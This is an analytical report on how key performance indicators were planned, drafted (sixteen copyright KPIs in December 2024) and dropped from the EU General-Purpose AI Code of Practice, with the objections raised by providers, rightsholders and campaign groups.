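# Key performance indicators in the drafts of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and their removal

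## The Code of Practice and the role planned for performance indicators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document on how developers of AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, mainly large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A provider is a company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, and a signatory is a provider that has signed the Code. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input and that the Commission, the EU's executive, received the final version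 on 10 July 2025.

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a fact or figure that shows how far someone has carried out a promise. The drafters first planned to attach KPIs to the actions that signatories would promise. The November 2024 draft announced KPIs but contained none, and the December 2024 draft attached sixteen to copyright and none to transparency. The drafters then gave up the plan, and in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) they told readers not to expect any KPIs in the final text.

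Signing the Code is voluntary but has legal value. Under Article 53(4) of the AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means. Signatories can opt out of whole chapters, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that they then lose the benefit for the duties those chapters cover. Even for those who sign every chapter, the preamble states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code is still probably the easier way for most providers to demonstrate compliance, so it mattered how anyone would check that signatories were following it.

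### The drafters and their timetable

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, organised the drafting. It began with a public consultation in the summer of 2024. The law firm Wiggin noted at the time that the AI Office was asking respondents to propose effective KPIs. Communia (2024), an association that defends the public domain, published its response to the questionnaire, which closed on 18 September. The AI Office received 427 submissions.

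An opening plenary followed on 30 September, with nearly 1,000 participants according to *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024). Four working groups then divided the work. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright. Working Groups 2 to 4 wrote what became the systemic-risk part, which applies only to providers of the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause EU-wide damage. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert chaired Working Group 1, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chairs.

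The AI Office held a workshop for providers on 23 October. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists that workshop, along with the consultation, as a basis of the first draft. This is relevant to any later argument about who influenced the text, but it does not show what providers said at the workshop about indicators.

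Participants had two weeks to review and comment on the 36-page first draft. The chairs published it on 14 November 2024, the working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, the plenary met on 22 November, and written comments were due by noon on 28 November. The schedule was tight because the Act required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to lay down its own common rules if no code was final by 2 August.

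### The duties that Working Group 1 covered

Article 53(1) sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and Working Group 1 based its part of the November draft on three of them.

Point (a) requires a provider to draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, to keep it up to date, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Point (b) requires the provider to give different information to downstream providers, the companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. These companies need to understand what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have their own duties under the Act. Neither point applies to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model carries systemic risk.

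Point (c) concerns copyright and has no open-source exemption. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rights reservations. A 2019 EU directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, on certain conditions. A rightsholder, the owner of the copyright or a related right in a work, may reserve the work against such mining, except where the mining is for scientific research. A provider needs permission to mine a reserved work. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to list what automated crawlers may not collect.

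The remaining duty, in point (d), is to publish a summary of the content used for training. Under the Act, the AI Office provides a template for this summary.

### The legal origin of the indicators

The idea of including KPIs came from the Act itself. Under Article 56(4), the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, "shall aim to ensure" that codes of practice state their objectives and contain "commitments or measures, including key performance indicators as appropriate" to achieve them.

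This wording requires the two bodies only to aim at a result, and KPIs form part of that result only where they are appropriate. Article 56 neither defines KPIs nor sets a test for when they are appropriate. The paragraph is hard to read as making KPIs compulsory, and the Commission evidently did not read it that way. According to the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission's later opinion on the final Code noted the lack of formal KPIs but still found the reporting commitments adequate. The paragraph still gave the drafters a clear mandate to include KPIs if they saw a use for them.

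Under paragraph 5, the AI Office is to aim to ensure that participants report to it regularly on how they have implemented their commitments, on the measures they have taken and on the outcomes, "including as measured against the key performance indicators as appropriate". So the legislators saw KPIs as a standard for signatories to use in their own reports. They also meant the reports to cover outcomes, which a provider can fail to achieve even if it takes every step it promised.

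The last sentence of paragraph 5 is firmer because it omits "aim to" and "as appropriate". KPIs and reporting commitments "shall reflect differences in size and capacity between various participants", so if a code has KPIs, a start-up should not face the same ones as a company with thousands of engineers.

All of this is still law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed only paragraph 6 of the article, which covers who assesses whether a code is adequate.

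### How an indicator differs from a duty

In European air traffic, for example, the EU's aim is for flights to do less harm to the environment, which nobody can measure directly. The European Commission's performance scheme for air traffic therefore uses an indicator, the average extra distance that aircraft fly compared with the great-circle route, which is the shortest line between two points on the globe. The scheme also sets a target for this indicator. The extra distance may not exceed 2.80% in 2025, and the limit falls each year to 2.66% in 2029. One could drop the target and still learn something from the indicator each year.

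The indicator can also fail to track the aim. It covers only the horizontal path, so an aircraft held at a low altitude burns more fuel without changing the figure. Anyone who writes KPIs faces this problem, and it is worse where the duty is a matter of judgement. A provider may have an excellent copyright policy on paper while its crawlers collect works whose owners have reserved their rights. A KPI that measured only whether the policy existed would not detect this.

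The chairs named one EU precedent among the texts that had informed them, the Code of Practice on Disinformation, under which online platforms and advertising companies make commitments against false content. The 2022 version attaches two kinds of reporting item to its measures. In "qualitative reporting elements", signatories describe what they have done. "Service level indicators" are figures, such as the number of accounts removed, usually given by country. Signatories publish both in regular reports, and the code generally sets no threshold that the results must meet.

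### What the November 2024 draft required of a KPI

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024) had three levels, called Measures, Sub-Measures and KPIs. A Measure was a general promise, a Sub-Measure was a more specific action under it, and a KPI was evidence that the signatory had taken that action. In Measure 4, for example, signatories promised to respect rights reservations when mining text and data. Under Sub-Measure 4.1, they would use only crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. The draft listed no KPI for this Sub-Measure.

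(In December the chairs renamed the levels. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* the general promise is a Commitment, the action is a Measure, and the KPI keeps its name. They also changed a verb. In November KPIs were to "evidence" compliance, whereas in December they were to "track" the Measures, which sounds rather less like proof.)

The chairs described in some detail what a good KPI would look like. It had to be specific, so that providers would know as clearly as possible how to satisfy a Sub-Measure. It also had to be proportionate under the usual test of EU law, meaning suitable and necessary for its purpose and not excessively burdensome. KPIs had to be hard to circumvent, so the drafters meant to avoid "the unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", and the AI Office would watch for KPIs that providers could game. The Code was also to allow KPIs to be updated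 faster than usual, because the technology would change. Finally, KPIs had to take account of the provider's size, with simplified ways to comply for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and start-ups.

A single KPI may not be able to have all of these qualities. The more specific a KPI is, the sooner it goes out of date, and most things that are easy to count are proxies for something else. The chairs openly acknowledged the first problem, writing that the Code had to strike a balance between concrete requirements and flexibility. They proposed to handle it by pointing providers to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and AI Office guidance. The word "unnecessary" in the passage on proxies suggests that they knew about the second problem too.

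The principles also fit the systemic-risk part much better than the part that Working Group 1 wrote. Their main illustration is an "if-then" rule under which, if a model has capability X, the provider must have mitigations Y in place, guided by KPIs Z. The chairs suggested several KPIs per Sub-Measure where a risk was severe. There is no comparable illustration for a documentation form or a copyright policy, where the question is more often whether the provider has done the work properly than how dangerous something is.

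### A draft without indicators

The chairs attached no KPI to any transparency or copyright measure in November 2024.

The draft had two Measures on transparency, one for documentation owed to the AI Office and one for documentation owed to downstream providers. Neither had Sub-Measures, and both relied on a single table of fifteen kinds of information, with ticks to show who should receive each. For example, information on how the model interacts with outside hardware and software would go only to downstream providers, while details of computing resources and energy consumption would go only to the authorities. The table was already close to a checklist, so a separate indicator might have looked superfluous, though the chairs did not give that as a reason.

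In the copyright section, by contrast, several of the twelve Sub-Measures under Measures 3 to 5 used terms open to dispute. Signatories would make "reasonable" checks on datasets bought from third parties and take "reasonable" measures to keep their crawlers away from piracy websites. They would use "best efforts" to recognise machine-readable reservations other than robots.txt, and publish "adequate" information about how they complied. A KPI could have defined what is reasonable for a company that crawls billions of pages, or at least provided a number to argue about. The draft did give the AI Office another way to check, since signatories would have to provide information about their data sources and authorisations on request. It also allowed for company size without KPIs, by exempting SMEs from two of the twelve Sub-Measures, one on preventing infringing output and one on developing new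 standards for rights reservations.

The chairs attributed the absence of KPIs to time constraints and the high-level nature of a first draft, and wrote that it was "not a final decision". There is good reason to believe them, since the working groups had started only in October and KPIs were missing from all 22 Measures, including the seventeen on systemic risk, for which the drafting principles seem to have been written. If the chairs had left KPIs out to avoid a dispute with providers or rightsholders over copyright, other parts of the draft would probably have included them.

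The only open question in Working Group 1's part of the draft was about adding detail to the transparency table, but in the conclusion the chairs invited comments on which KPIs future versions should contain. Their survey on the draft received 354 submissions. The second draft came out three weeks after comments closed, on 19 December according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

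## The sixteen copyright indicators in the December 2024 draft

The second draft put all the copyright promises under a single Commitment, to have a copyright policy, and divided that Commitment into eleven Measures. Seven Measures had one KPI each, three had two, and the Measure on drawing up the policy had three.

The table below lists the sixteen copyright KPIs in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Measure 2.9 concerns overfitting, where a model learns its training data so closely that it can produce output identical or recognisably similar to works in that data.

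| KPI | What the Measure committed the signatory to do | What the signatory had to show under the KPI | Kind of evidence | Applies to SMEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Draw up, update and carry out an internal copyright policy for all phases of a model's development, and assign responsibility for it | A single approved document that sets out the policy | Policy document | Yes |
| 2.1.2 | As for 2.1.1 | A record of changes to the policy | Policy document | Yes |
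| 2.1.3 | As for 2.1.1 | The unit or people responsible for the policy | Policy document | No |
| 2.2.1 | Publish a summary of the policy and keep it up to date | The current summary on its website | Publication | Yes |
| 2.3.1 | Make reasonable efforts to check that datasets from third parties comply with copyright law | All assurances obtained from the third parties | Internal record | Yes |
| 2.3.2 | As for 2.3.1 | Its own assessments of compliance | Internal record | No |
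| 2.4.1 | Make reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to the works it mines | The steps it took to ensure lawful access | Internal record | No |
| 2.5.1 | Take reasonable measures to keep its crawlers off widely known piracy websites | The list of piracy websites it excludes | Internal record | No |
| 2.6.1 | Use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt | The name of any new or modified crawler and the purpose of each crawler, in the policy | Policy document | Yes |
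| 2.7.1 | Make best efforts to respect other machine-readable rights reservations | A list, in the policy, of the other methods it honours and since when | Policy document | Yes |
| 2.7.2 | As for 2.7.1, with encouragement to help develop new standards | A record of the relevant standard-setting meetings it attended | Internal record | No |
| 2.8.1 | Make public how it respects rights reservations, including the names of all its crawlers | This information on its website | Publication | Yes |
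| 2.9.1 | Make best efforts to prevent overfitting | The steps it took against overfitting, in the policy | Policy document | No |
| 2.10.1 | Prohibit copyright-infringing uses of the model in its terms or a similar document | A document that contains the prohibition | Policy document | Yes |
| 2.11.1 | Designate a point of contact for rightsholders and let them complain electronically | The point of contact, with easily accessible information about it | Publication | Yes |
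| 2.11.2 | As for 2.11.1 | A process for handling complaints, set out in the policy, and a notice on its website that rightsholders can complain | Process | No |

Seven of the KPIs concern a policy document and its contents. For six, the document is the internal copyright policy, and for KPI 2.10.1 it is the terms that users of the model accept. (KPI 2.1.3 fits best in this group because it concerns responsibility for the policy, though it does not specify where a signatory writes down who is responsible.) Another five KPIs call for internal records, and three call for a publication. Only KPI 2.11.2 calls for a process, which the signatory would show mainly by describing it in the policy.

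Most of this evidence would have stayed inside the company. A rightsholder could have read the summary of the policy, the information about rights reservations and the contact details, but would have had no right to see the list of excluded piracy sites or the assessments of purchased datasets.

### Evidence without targets

None of the sixteen copyright KPIs contains a number or a target, though many KPIs in the systemic-risk part of the same draft do. For example, at least 80% of a provider's evaluations for the highest tier of risk were to be state of the art. Large providers were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, and providers were to apply the listed security measures to 100% of the copies of their unreleased model weights. Some systemic-risk KPIs, such as those on whistleblowing, called for documents, much as the copyright KPIs did. The chairs did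 not explain why the two parts differed so much.

At least some of the copyright Measures could have had a numerical KPI. To test Measure 2.6, an auditor could take a thousand websites whose robots.txt files exclude a provider's crawler and count how many the crawler visited anyway. Under KPI 2.6.1, the provider would only have given the names and purposes of its crawlers.

Other Measures would have been much harder to put into figures. Calculating the percentage of lawfully accessed works, for instance, requires a legal judgement about each work. Communia's *WG 1* (2025), a response to the draft, notes that EU courts have yet to interpret "lawfully accessible". Under Measure 2.3, signatories also did not have to check third-party datasets work by work, which rules out an exact count of infringing items in them.

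The KPIs also do not specify how much effort is enough. Five of the eleven Measures depend on "reasonable and proportionate" or "best" efforts. Under KPI 2.4.1, a signatory would document what it had done to ensure lawful access, and a company that had done very little could document that in full. The two KPIs for Measure 2.11 go slightly further by requiring "adequate" information about the contact point and a process that handles complaints "adequately", but the draft has no test for either word.

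The KPIs could still have some use. If one provider listed twelve excluded piracy sites and another listed four thousand, the AI Office would know which to question first. The start dates required by KPI 2.7.1 could show whether a provider already honoured a particular kind of reservation when it collected a particular work. But someone would have to read the documents and judge them, and the draft did not set a standard for doing so.

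### Repetitions and additions

KPI 2.10.1 adds nothing to its Measure. The signatory commits to prohibiting infringing uses in its terms, and the KPI is met if the terms contain that prohibition. KPI 2.8.1 adds almost nothing, since its Measure already commits the signatory to making the information public and mentions a website in passing. KPIs 2.4.1 and 2.9.1 add only a duty to write down what the signatory did.

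Other KPIs go further than their Measures. Measure 2.5 commits signatories to reasonable steps against crawling piracy sites and encourages them to take official exclusion lists into account, but it does not commit them to keeping their own list. KPI 2.5.1 depends on such a list. KPI 2.1.2 adds a version history, which the AI Office could use to check what the policy required when a model was trained. KPI 2.11.2 adds an internal procedure, whereas its Measure only obliges signatories to let rightsholders submit complaints.

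KPI 2.7.2 is the oddest of these additions because Measure 2.7 only encourages signatories to take part in developing new standards for rights reservations, yet the KPI is a record of the meetings they attended. It is unclear whether a company that attended none would fail the KPI or just have an empty record. Attendance is also a poor measure of contribution, since a company can send someone to every meeting to argue against a new standard.

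One KPI, 2.6.1, does not match the Measures. It covers the names of new or modified crawlers, but signatories already commit under Measure 2.8 to publishing the names of all their crawlers, as Communia pointed out. The second half of Measure 2.6 has no KPI. It encourages providers that also run a search engine to make sure that blocking their AI crawler does not make a website harder to find in search.

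The draft left the legal force of the KPIs unclear, so it mattered whether a KPI went beyond its Measure. Signatories committed to adopting the Measures, and the KPIs were there to track them. On that reading, a company without a list of excluded piracy sites could still comply with Measure 2.5 in another way, such as by crawling only sites it had approved in advance.

Readers of the draft did not all distinguish the KPIs from the Measures in the same way. Slaughter and May's *Copyright, general purpose AI and the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the draft, describes Measure 2.2 as a duty to publish the policy summary on the provider's website, although only the KPI mentions the website. Communia wanted the chairs to put the website requirement in the Measure, "and not merely on the KPI", which suggests that the association considered a KPI weaker than a commitment.

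### The exemptions for SMEs

Seven of the sixteen KPIs do not apply to SMEs: 2.1.3, 2.3.2, 2.4.1, 2.5.1, 2.7.2, 2.9.1 and 2.11.2. These exemptions cover four of the five KPIs on internal records but none of the three on publication.

In six of the seven cases, SMEs are exempt only from providing the evidence. For instance, an SME would still commit to reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access, but would not have to document them under a KPI. In the seventh, 2.11.2, the chairs also released SMEs from the commitment to let rightsholders lodge complaints, though an SME would still need a point of contact.

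As a result, the Measures on lawful access, piracy websites and overfitting have no KPI for SMEs. A small company can do as much harm to rightsholders in these areas as a large one, because how much material a crawler collects depends on computing resources, not the number of employees. After the third draft, Wolters Kluwer remarked that the Code's exclusions for SMEs may look like a loophole, given how popular AI start-ups are.

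The exemptions also depend on which companies count as SMEs. Under the European Commission's *SME definition*, an SME must have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. The chairs presumably meant this general EU definition. The AI Act had no definition of its own until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a corresponding one.

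### A worked example

Suppose two companies sign the December 2024 draft of the Code. One is a large provider with 4,000 employees, and the other is a start-up with 40 employees and a turnover of €5 million. Each trains a language model, collects text with a crawler it has just built, and buys a private archive of magazine articles from a data broker.

Both companies would have to hold the following evidence:

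- a single approved document with the copyright policy, and a record of its versions (2.1.1, 2.1.2);
- in that document, the crawler's name and purpose, and a list of the rights reservations other than robots.txt that the company honours, with start dates (2.6.1, 2.7.1);
- on the website, a summary of the policy, an account of how the company respects rights reservations, and the contact point for rightsholders (2.2.1, 2.8.1, 2.11.1);
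- the broker's assurances about the copyright status of the archive (2.3.1);
- terms of use that prohibit copyright-infringing uses of the model (2.10.1).

The large provider would also need:

- the name of the team or person responsible for the policy (2.1.3);
- its own assessment of whether the archive complies with copyright law (2.3.2);
- a record of how it ensured lawful access to the pages it crawled (2.4.1);
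- the list of piracy websites that its crawler skips (2.5.1);
- a record of any standard-setting meetings it attended (2.7.2);
- a description in the policy of its steps against overfitting (2.9.1);
- a complaints procedure in the policy, and a notice on the website that rightsholders can complain (2.11.2).

Suppose the broker copied some of the articles without permission and gave both companies a false assurance. Measure 2.3 commits both to reasonable efforts to examine whether the assurance is plausible, but only the large provider has the extra KPI, which requires it to keep a record of having done so. That KPI makes a difference even though it contains no number, because the start-up's KPI evidence would be the same whether it examined the archive carefully or not at all.

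If instead a fault made both crawlers ignore robots.txt on some websites, all the evidence on both lists could still be in order. Rightsholders would probably notice first, from their own websites' visit records.

### Why the transparency part had no indicators

The December draft has two Measures on transparency and no KPI for either. Under Measure 1.1, signatories would draw up the information in a long table (Table 1), keep it up to date and provide it to those entitled to it. Under Measure 1.2, they would control the quality of this information, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended changes.

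The table has fifteen main entries, as in November, but the chairs added much more detail. Seven entries go in full to both the authorities and downstream providers, four only to the authorities and two only to downstream providers. For the other two entries, on the model's architecture and on its data, downstream providers receive the general description and the authorities receive everything.

Many of the items in the table are figures. A provider would state how many parameters (the values a model learns in training) the model has and how many are active when it is in use. For training, it would report the number of hardware units, days and computing operations, the energy in megawatt-hours and the associated emissions. It would also give the share of its data from each source, such as web crawling, licensed collections or users. The copyright KPIs called for no figures, but those in the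 table describe the model, and the draft set no target for any of them.

The table could again serve as a checklist for Measure 1.1, but not for Measure 1.2, because it omits quality control and protection against changes. A KPI could have covered these, for example the date when someone last checked the documentation against the model. The chairs gave no reason specific to transparency and again attributed missing KPIs to a lack of time.

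The table also required some of the information that the copyright KPIs did not require from SMEs. A provider would list the names its crawlers use to identify themselves to websites, describe in general terms how each crawler follows robots.txt, and describe any methods it used to handle copyrighted material in its data. Only the authorities would receive this information, and the transparency part had no exemption for SMEs. The start-up in the example would therefore have had to document its approach unless the open-source exemption covered its model.

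### The drafters' caveat

The chairs called the KPIs in the draft "preliminary, and subject to review and revision". They expected the final Code to be more detailed, especially in its KPIs, and strongly encouraged comments on them. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) likewise refers to "preliminary examples". The systemic-risk part of the draft has the heading "Potential Key Performance Indicators". The copyright part does not use the word "potential", but the caveat at the front of the draft covers both parts.

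The text shows other signs of being unfinished. One KPI on the security of model weights appears twice, the second time under an unrelated Measure on public disclosure. According to footnotes in the copyright part, the chairs still planned to align Measures 2.2 and 2.8 and KPI 2.8.1 with the AI Office's template for the public summary of training content.

Participants could comment until noon on 15 January 2025, less than four weeks after publication and with the Christmas holidays in between. The AI Office's feedback form, which Communia published with its own answers, listed each of the sixteen KPIs separately. Respondents could say that a KPI was close to where it needed to be, that it needed light or substantial editing, or that the chairs should remove it. They could also suggest KPIs for the two transparency Measures, which had none, and say whether the draft took adequate account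 of providers' size and capacity.

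## What providers and rightsholders objected to

The AI Office promised to keep the survey answers on the December draft confidential. The public evidence therefore consists of what participants published, what leaked, and what companies disclosed in the German lobby register, where lobbyists list the papers they send to ministries and members of parliament.

The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025) is a confidential seven-page joint text in which a group of unnamed model providers appeal to the chairs and the AI Office. Google Germany sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft came out, and it is included in the company's entry in the Lobbyregister, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Google had sent its own two-page paper, the *Summary of the AI Act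 Code of Practice* (2025), to the finance ministry on 17 February. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), also two pages long, has no company name on it, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 10 February.

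The companies probably wrote more about KPIs than these short papers contain. On 15 January, the day the survey closed, Google also sent the economy ministry a 102-page document, which is long enough that it could well discuss each KPI.

### The burden of proof

In the joint paper, the providers write that "a considerable number of commitments, measures and KPIs" still concern them. They name only one copyright KPI, 2.4.1, the record of the steps a signatory took to ensure lawful access to the works it mines. They want the chairs to delete it along with Measures 2.3 (third-party datasets) and 2.4 (lawful access), because all three would make signatories "proactively demonstrate proof of compliance".

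They argue that regulators usually require companies to have policies and then enforce the rules where necessary, without demanding proof in advance. They also argue that the provisions reverse the burden of proof in copyright law, because developers might have to prove that their systems do not infringe, when normally the person alleging an infringement has to substantiate it. Microsoft makes the same point against the two Measures but does not mention the KPI.

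KPI 2.4.1 does not fit this description. A signatory would meet it by documenting what it had done, even if some of the works later turned out to have come from an unlawful source. The KPI would also leave the burden of proof in court unchanged. A publisher that sued would still have to show that the provider had copied its work. The provider would then probably rely on the text and data mining exception, and whoever relies on an exception generally has to show that its conditions are met. Before the AI Office, the burden is on providers anyway, because the AI Act requires them to demonstrate compliance whether or not they sign the Code.

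The argument is stronger against Measure 2.3, under which a signatory had to form a view on whether someone else's dataset complied with copyright law. KPI 2.3.2, which covered the signatory's own assessments of such datasets, is therefore the closest to a proof of compliance, but the providers do not single it out. They also do not mention that if a court ordered a provider to hand over its documents, sparse records of lawful access could help the other side. That risk would be an understandable reason to dislike KPI 2.4.1, but it is not a reversal of the burden of proof.

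### Burden and vagueness

Some of the providers' other copyright complaints also concerned workload. They pointed out that little information may exist about a publicly available dataset, and that there may be nobody to ask for assurances. Communia, by contrast, welcomed Measure 2.3's separate duties for private and public datasets, under which the provider alone would assess the public ones. If Communia read the measure correctly, having nobody to ask would matter less, but the lack of information would still make the assessment difficult. The providers also questioned the point of contact in Measure 2.11, given how many rightsholders there are. They feared that complaints would turn into requests to remove works from the training data, which they said is impossible once the model is trained.

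The providers' remaining complaints were about unclear terms. They did not know what "lawful access" covered or which "widely used standards" for rights reservations they would have to follow under Measure 2.7, and they called overfitting a vague concept. These terms are all in the Measures, so deleting the KPIs would not have clarified them. KPI 2.7.1 might have helped, since every signatory would have listed the kinds of reservation it honours and the AI Office could have compared the lists. The drafters had evidently not settled which standards qualified, because the survey asked respondents which methods they considered widely used industry standards. Communia suggested that the AI Office keep an up-to-date list. The providers wanted Measure 2.7 removed, partly because no authoritative source exists on who owns which work.

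Both kinds of complaint are difficult to satisfy at once, because clarifying a vague term means adding detail, and the providers objected to detail elsewhere in the draft. In the transparency part, which had no KPIs, they asked to report the number of parameters in bands instead of exactly, and to replace the description of all tests with a general statement. They gave some specific reasons, such as the lack of an agreed method for measuring energy use and the security risk of disclosing data centre locations. Still, companies that resisted giving figures in a confidential form would probably not have welcomed numerical KPIs for copyright.

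The deletions that the joint paper requests in the copyright part would have removed five of the sixteen KPIs, those under Measures 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The providers raise no specific objection to Measures 2.1, 2.2, 2.6, 2.8 and 2.10, which had seven KPIs in total.

### The indicators for systemic risk

The providers commented much more on the KPIs in the systemic-risk part. The table lists every KPI or group of KPIs that they mention in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*.

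| KPIs | Subject | What the providers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4.1 | Record of steps to ensure lawful access | Removal |
| Those for Measure 6.4 | New evaluations of a model every six months | Evaluations only after material changes |
| Those for Measure 10.8 | Sharing tools and best practices for risk assessment | Removal |
| Those for Commitment 14 | Who in the company is responsible for systemic risk | Freedom for companies to decide |
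| 15.1 | Assessments every six months of whether the provider follows its own safety framework | Removal of the whole Commitment, or at least a yearly assessment |
| 15.4 and 15.5 | The same assessments | Removal |

These objections are more concrete than those about copyright, and some are persuasive. If a model and its uses have not changed, a second evaluation after six months may find nothing new, and it takes staff away from other safety work. However, a fixed date, though crude, makes it clear when an evaluation is due, while a provider that evaluates only after "material changes" has to decide for itself what is material.

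Microsoft, too, wanted to drop the six-monthly assessments, and it objected to committing a specific percentage of engineering hours. In its view, such a quota could lock in current methods of risk assessment and discourage automation. It seems to have had in mind KPIs like the draft's 10% quota for exploratory safety research. A provider that automated half of its red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) could do more testing in fewer hours, and so fall short of a quota.

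This example may also explain the broadest criticism of the KPIs. Google wrote in the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* that they "set perverse incentives and would distract from real model safety". Google named no KPI and did not describe the incentives, but the reference to safety suggests that it meant the KPIs in the systemic-risk part. Requiring providers to name their crawlers, for example, seems unlikely to create a perverse incentive. Among the copyright KPIs, 2.3.1 seems the most likely to create one, since a provider could collect assurances from data sellers and not look much further. Rightsholders raised this concern in January 2025, when a coalition from publishing, music and film warned the Commission that providers might escape liability by relying on weak guarantees from dataset compilers in countries where EU rules are difficult to enforce.

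None of the three papers proposes that the chairs abolish KPIs altogether. Google wanted them to serve the objectives of safety and transparency without prescribing how to achieve these. Microsoft wanted the KPIs for systemic risk to be "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible". For copyright, it preferred Measures that help providers set up policies and procedures, and the seven KPIs on policy documents were already fairly close to that. Outcome-oriented KPIs for copyright could have been tougher, such as a count of the websites that a crawler visited against the owners' wishes.

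The app industry association ACT was more supportive. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its response to the AI Office's general survey, it commended the chairs for including preliminary KPIs and asked for simpler duties and ready-made templates for SMEs.

### Communia's answers on individual indicators

Communia commented on eight of the sixteen copyright KPIs. It welcomed 2.2.1 and 2.8.1 because they required publication on the signatory's website. It objected that three others kept too much information internal. These covered the list of excluded piracy sites (2.5.1), the names and purposes of crawlers (2.6.1) and the list of other rights reservations that a signatory honours (2.7.1). Communia wrote that these KPIs would not be meaningful for rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest unless signatories published the information. It wanted all three items in the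 public summary of the copyright policy.

Publishing the lists would have been little extra work for providers, who would already have had them, and it would have let outsiders do some of the checking. For example, website owners could have looked for a crawler's name in their own visit records. However, a published list of piracy sites would also have served as a directory for anyone looking for pirated works, a drawback Communia does not discuss.

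For the remaining three KPIs, 2.4.1, 2.9.1 and 2.10.1, Communia referred to its objections to the Measures. Communia is not part of the industry, but it came close to the providers' position on lawful access, the subject of the only copyright KPI they named. The condition in the EU directive is that works are "lawfully accessible", and Communia said a provider can arguably meet it by not using illegal means to reach a work. It argued that a duty to ensure lawful access proactively would go further, raise compliance costs and weaken the exception for text and data mining.

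Communia wanted Measures 2.9 and 2.10 removed because, in its view, the copyright duty in the AI Act does not cover a model's output. It added that output can resemble a work without infringing copyright, for instance when it only imitates a style or is a parody. It also doubted that providers of open-source models could restrict how people use them. The providers agreed that the Measure on overfitting went beyond the law, but suggested dealing with the risk in the products built on a model. Communia had opposed that approach in the November draft as a threat to users' rights.

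### Rightsholders and the SME exemptions

On 17 February 2025, organisations of authors and performers wrote to the two responsible commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Glenn Micallef. They objected that the KPI exemptions would give SMEs the impression that certain copyright infringements were allowed. They argued that this would expose small companies, which the EU wants to support, to lawsuits. They thought that only the model's capacity should matter, not the provider's size. They added that authors, some of whom are SMEs themselves, bear a heavy administrative burden in protecting their rights.

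This objection somewhat overstates the exemptions in the draft, because in six of the seven cases SMEs kept the duty and were exempt only from the KPI. The objection is fairer about the impression the draft gave, since a start-up that read "does not apply to SMEs" below the Measure on piracy websites could easily misunderstand it. The proposed alternative also makes sense for copyright, but the chairs could not have adopted it in full, because the AI Act required them to consider company size as long as the Code had KPIs.

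The January coalition had taken the milder position that a company's size may affect how it fulfils its duties but cannot exempt it from them. The draft was already close to this position, except for the complaints procedure.

Providers and rightsholders objected mainly to the Measures. They especially criticized the phrase "reasonable and proportionate efforts" in the Measure on lawful access, which they saw as weaker than the law, and the preference for robots.txt over other ways to reserve rights. The KPIs were secondary for both groups, and neither asked the chairs to drop them.

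### Providers' access to the drafters

The best-documented criticism of the process comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) draws on leaked lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. The groups found that model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to the groups' sources, did not receive the minutes they had been promised. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

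Google, however, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders were far more numerous, but they did not have the same advantage in time with the chairs.

The Commission did not reply to the two groups before they published. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier later denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the provider-only workshops, one of which the Commission itself had listed as a basis of the first draft. The Commission would have had a better defence if it had cited the Act, which allows the AI Office to invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society and others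 "may support the process". Also, only providers can sign the Code, and the chairs were free to meet other stakeholders who asked.

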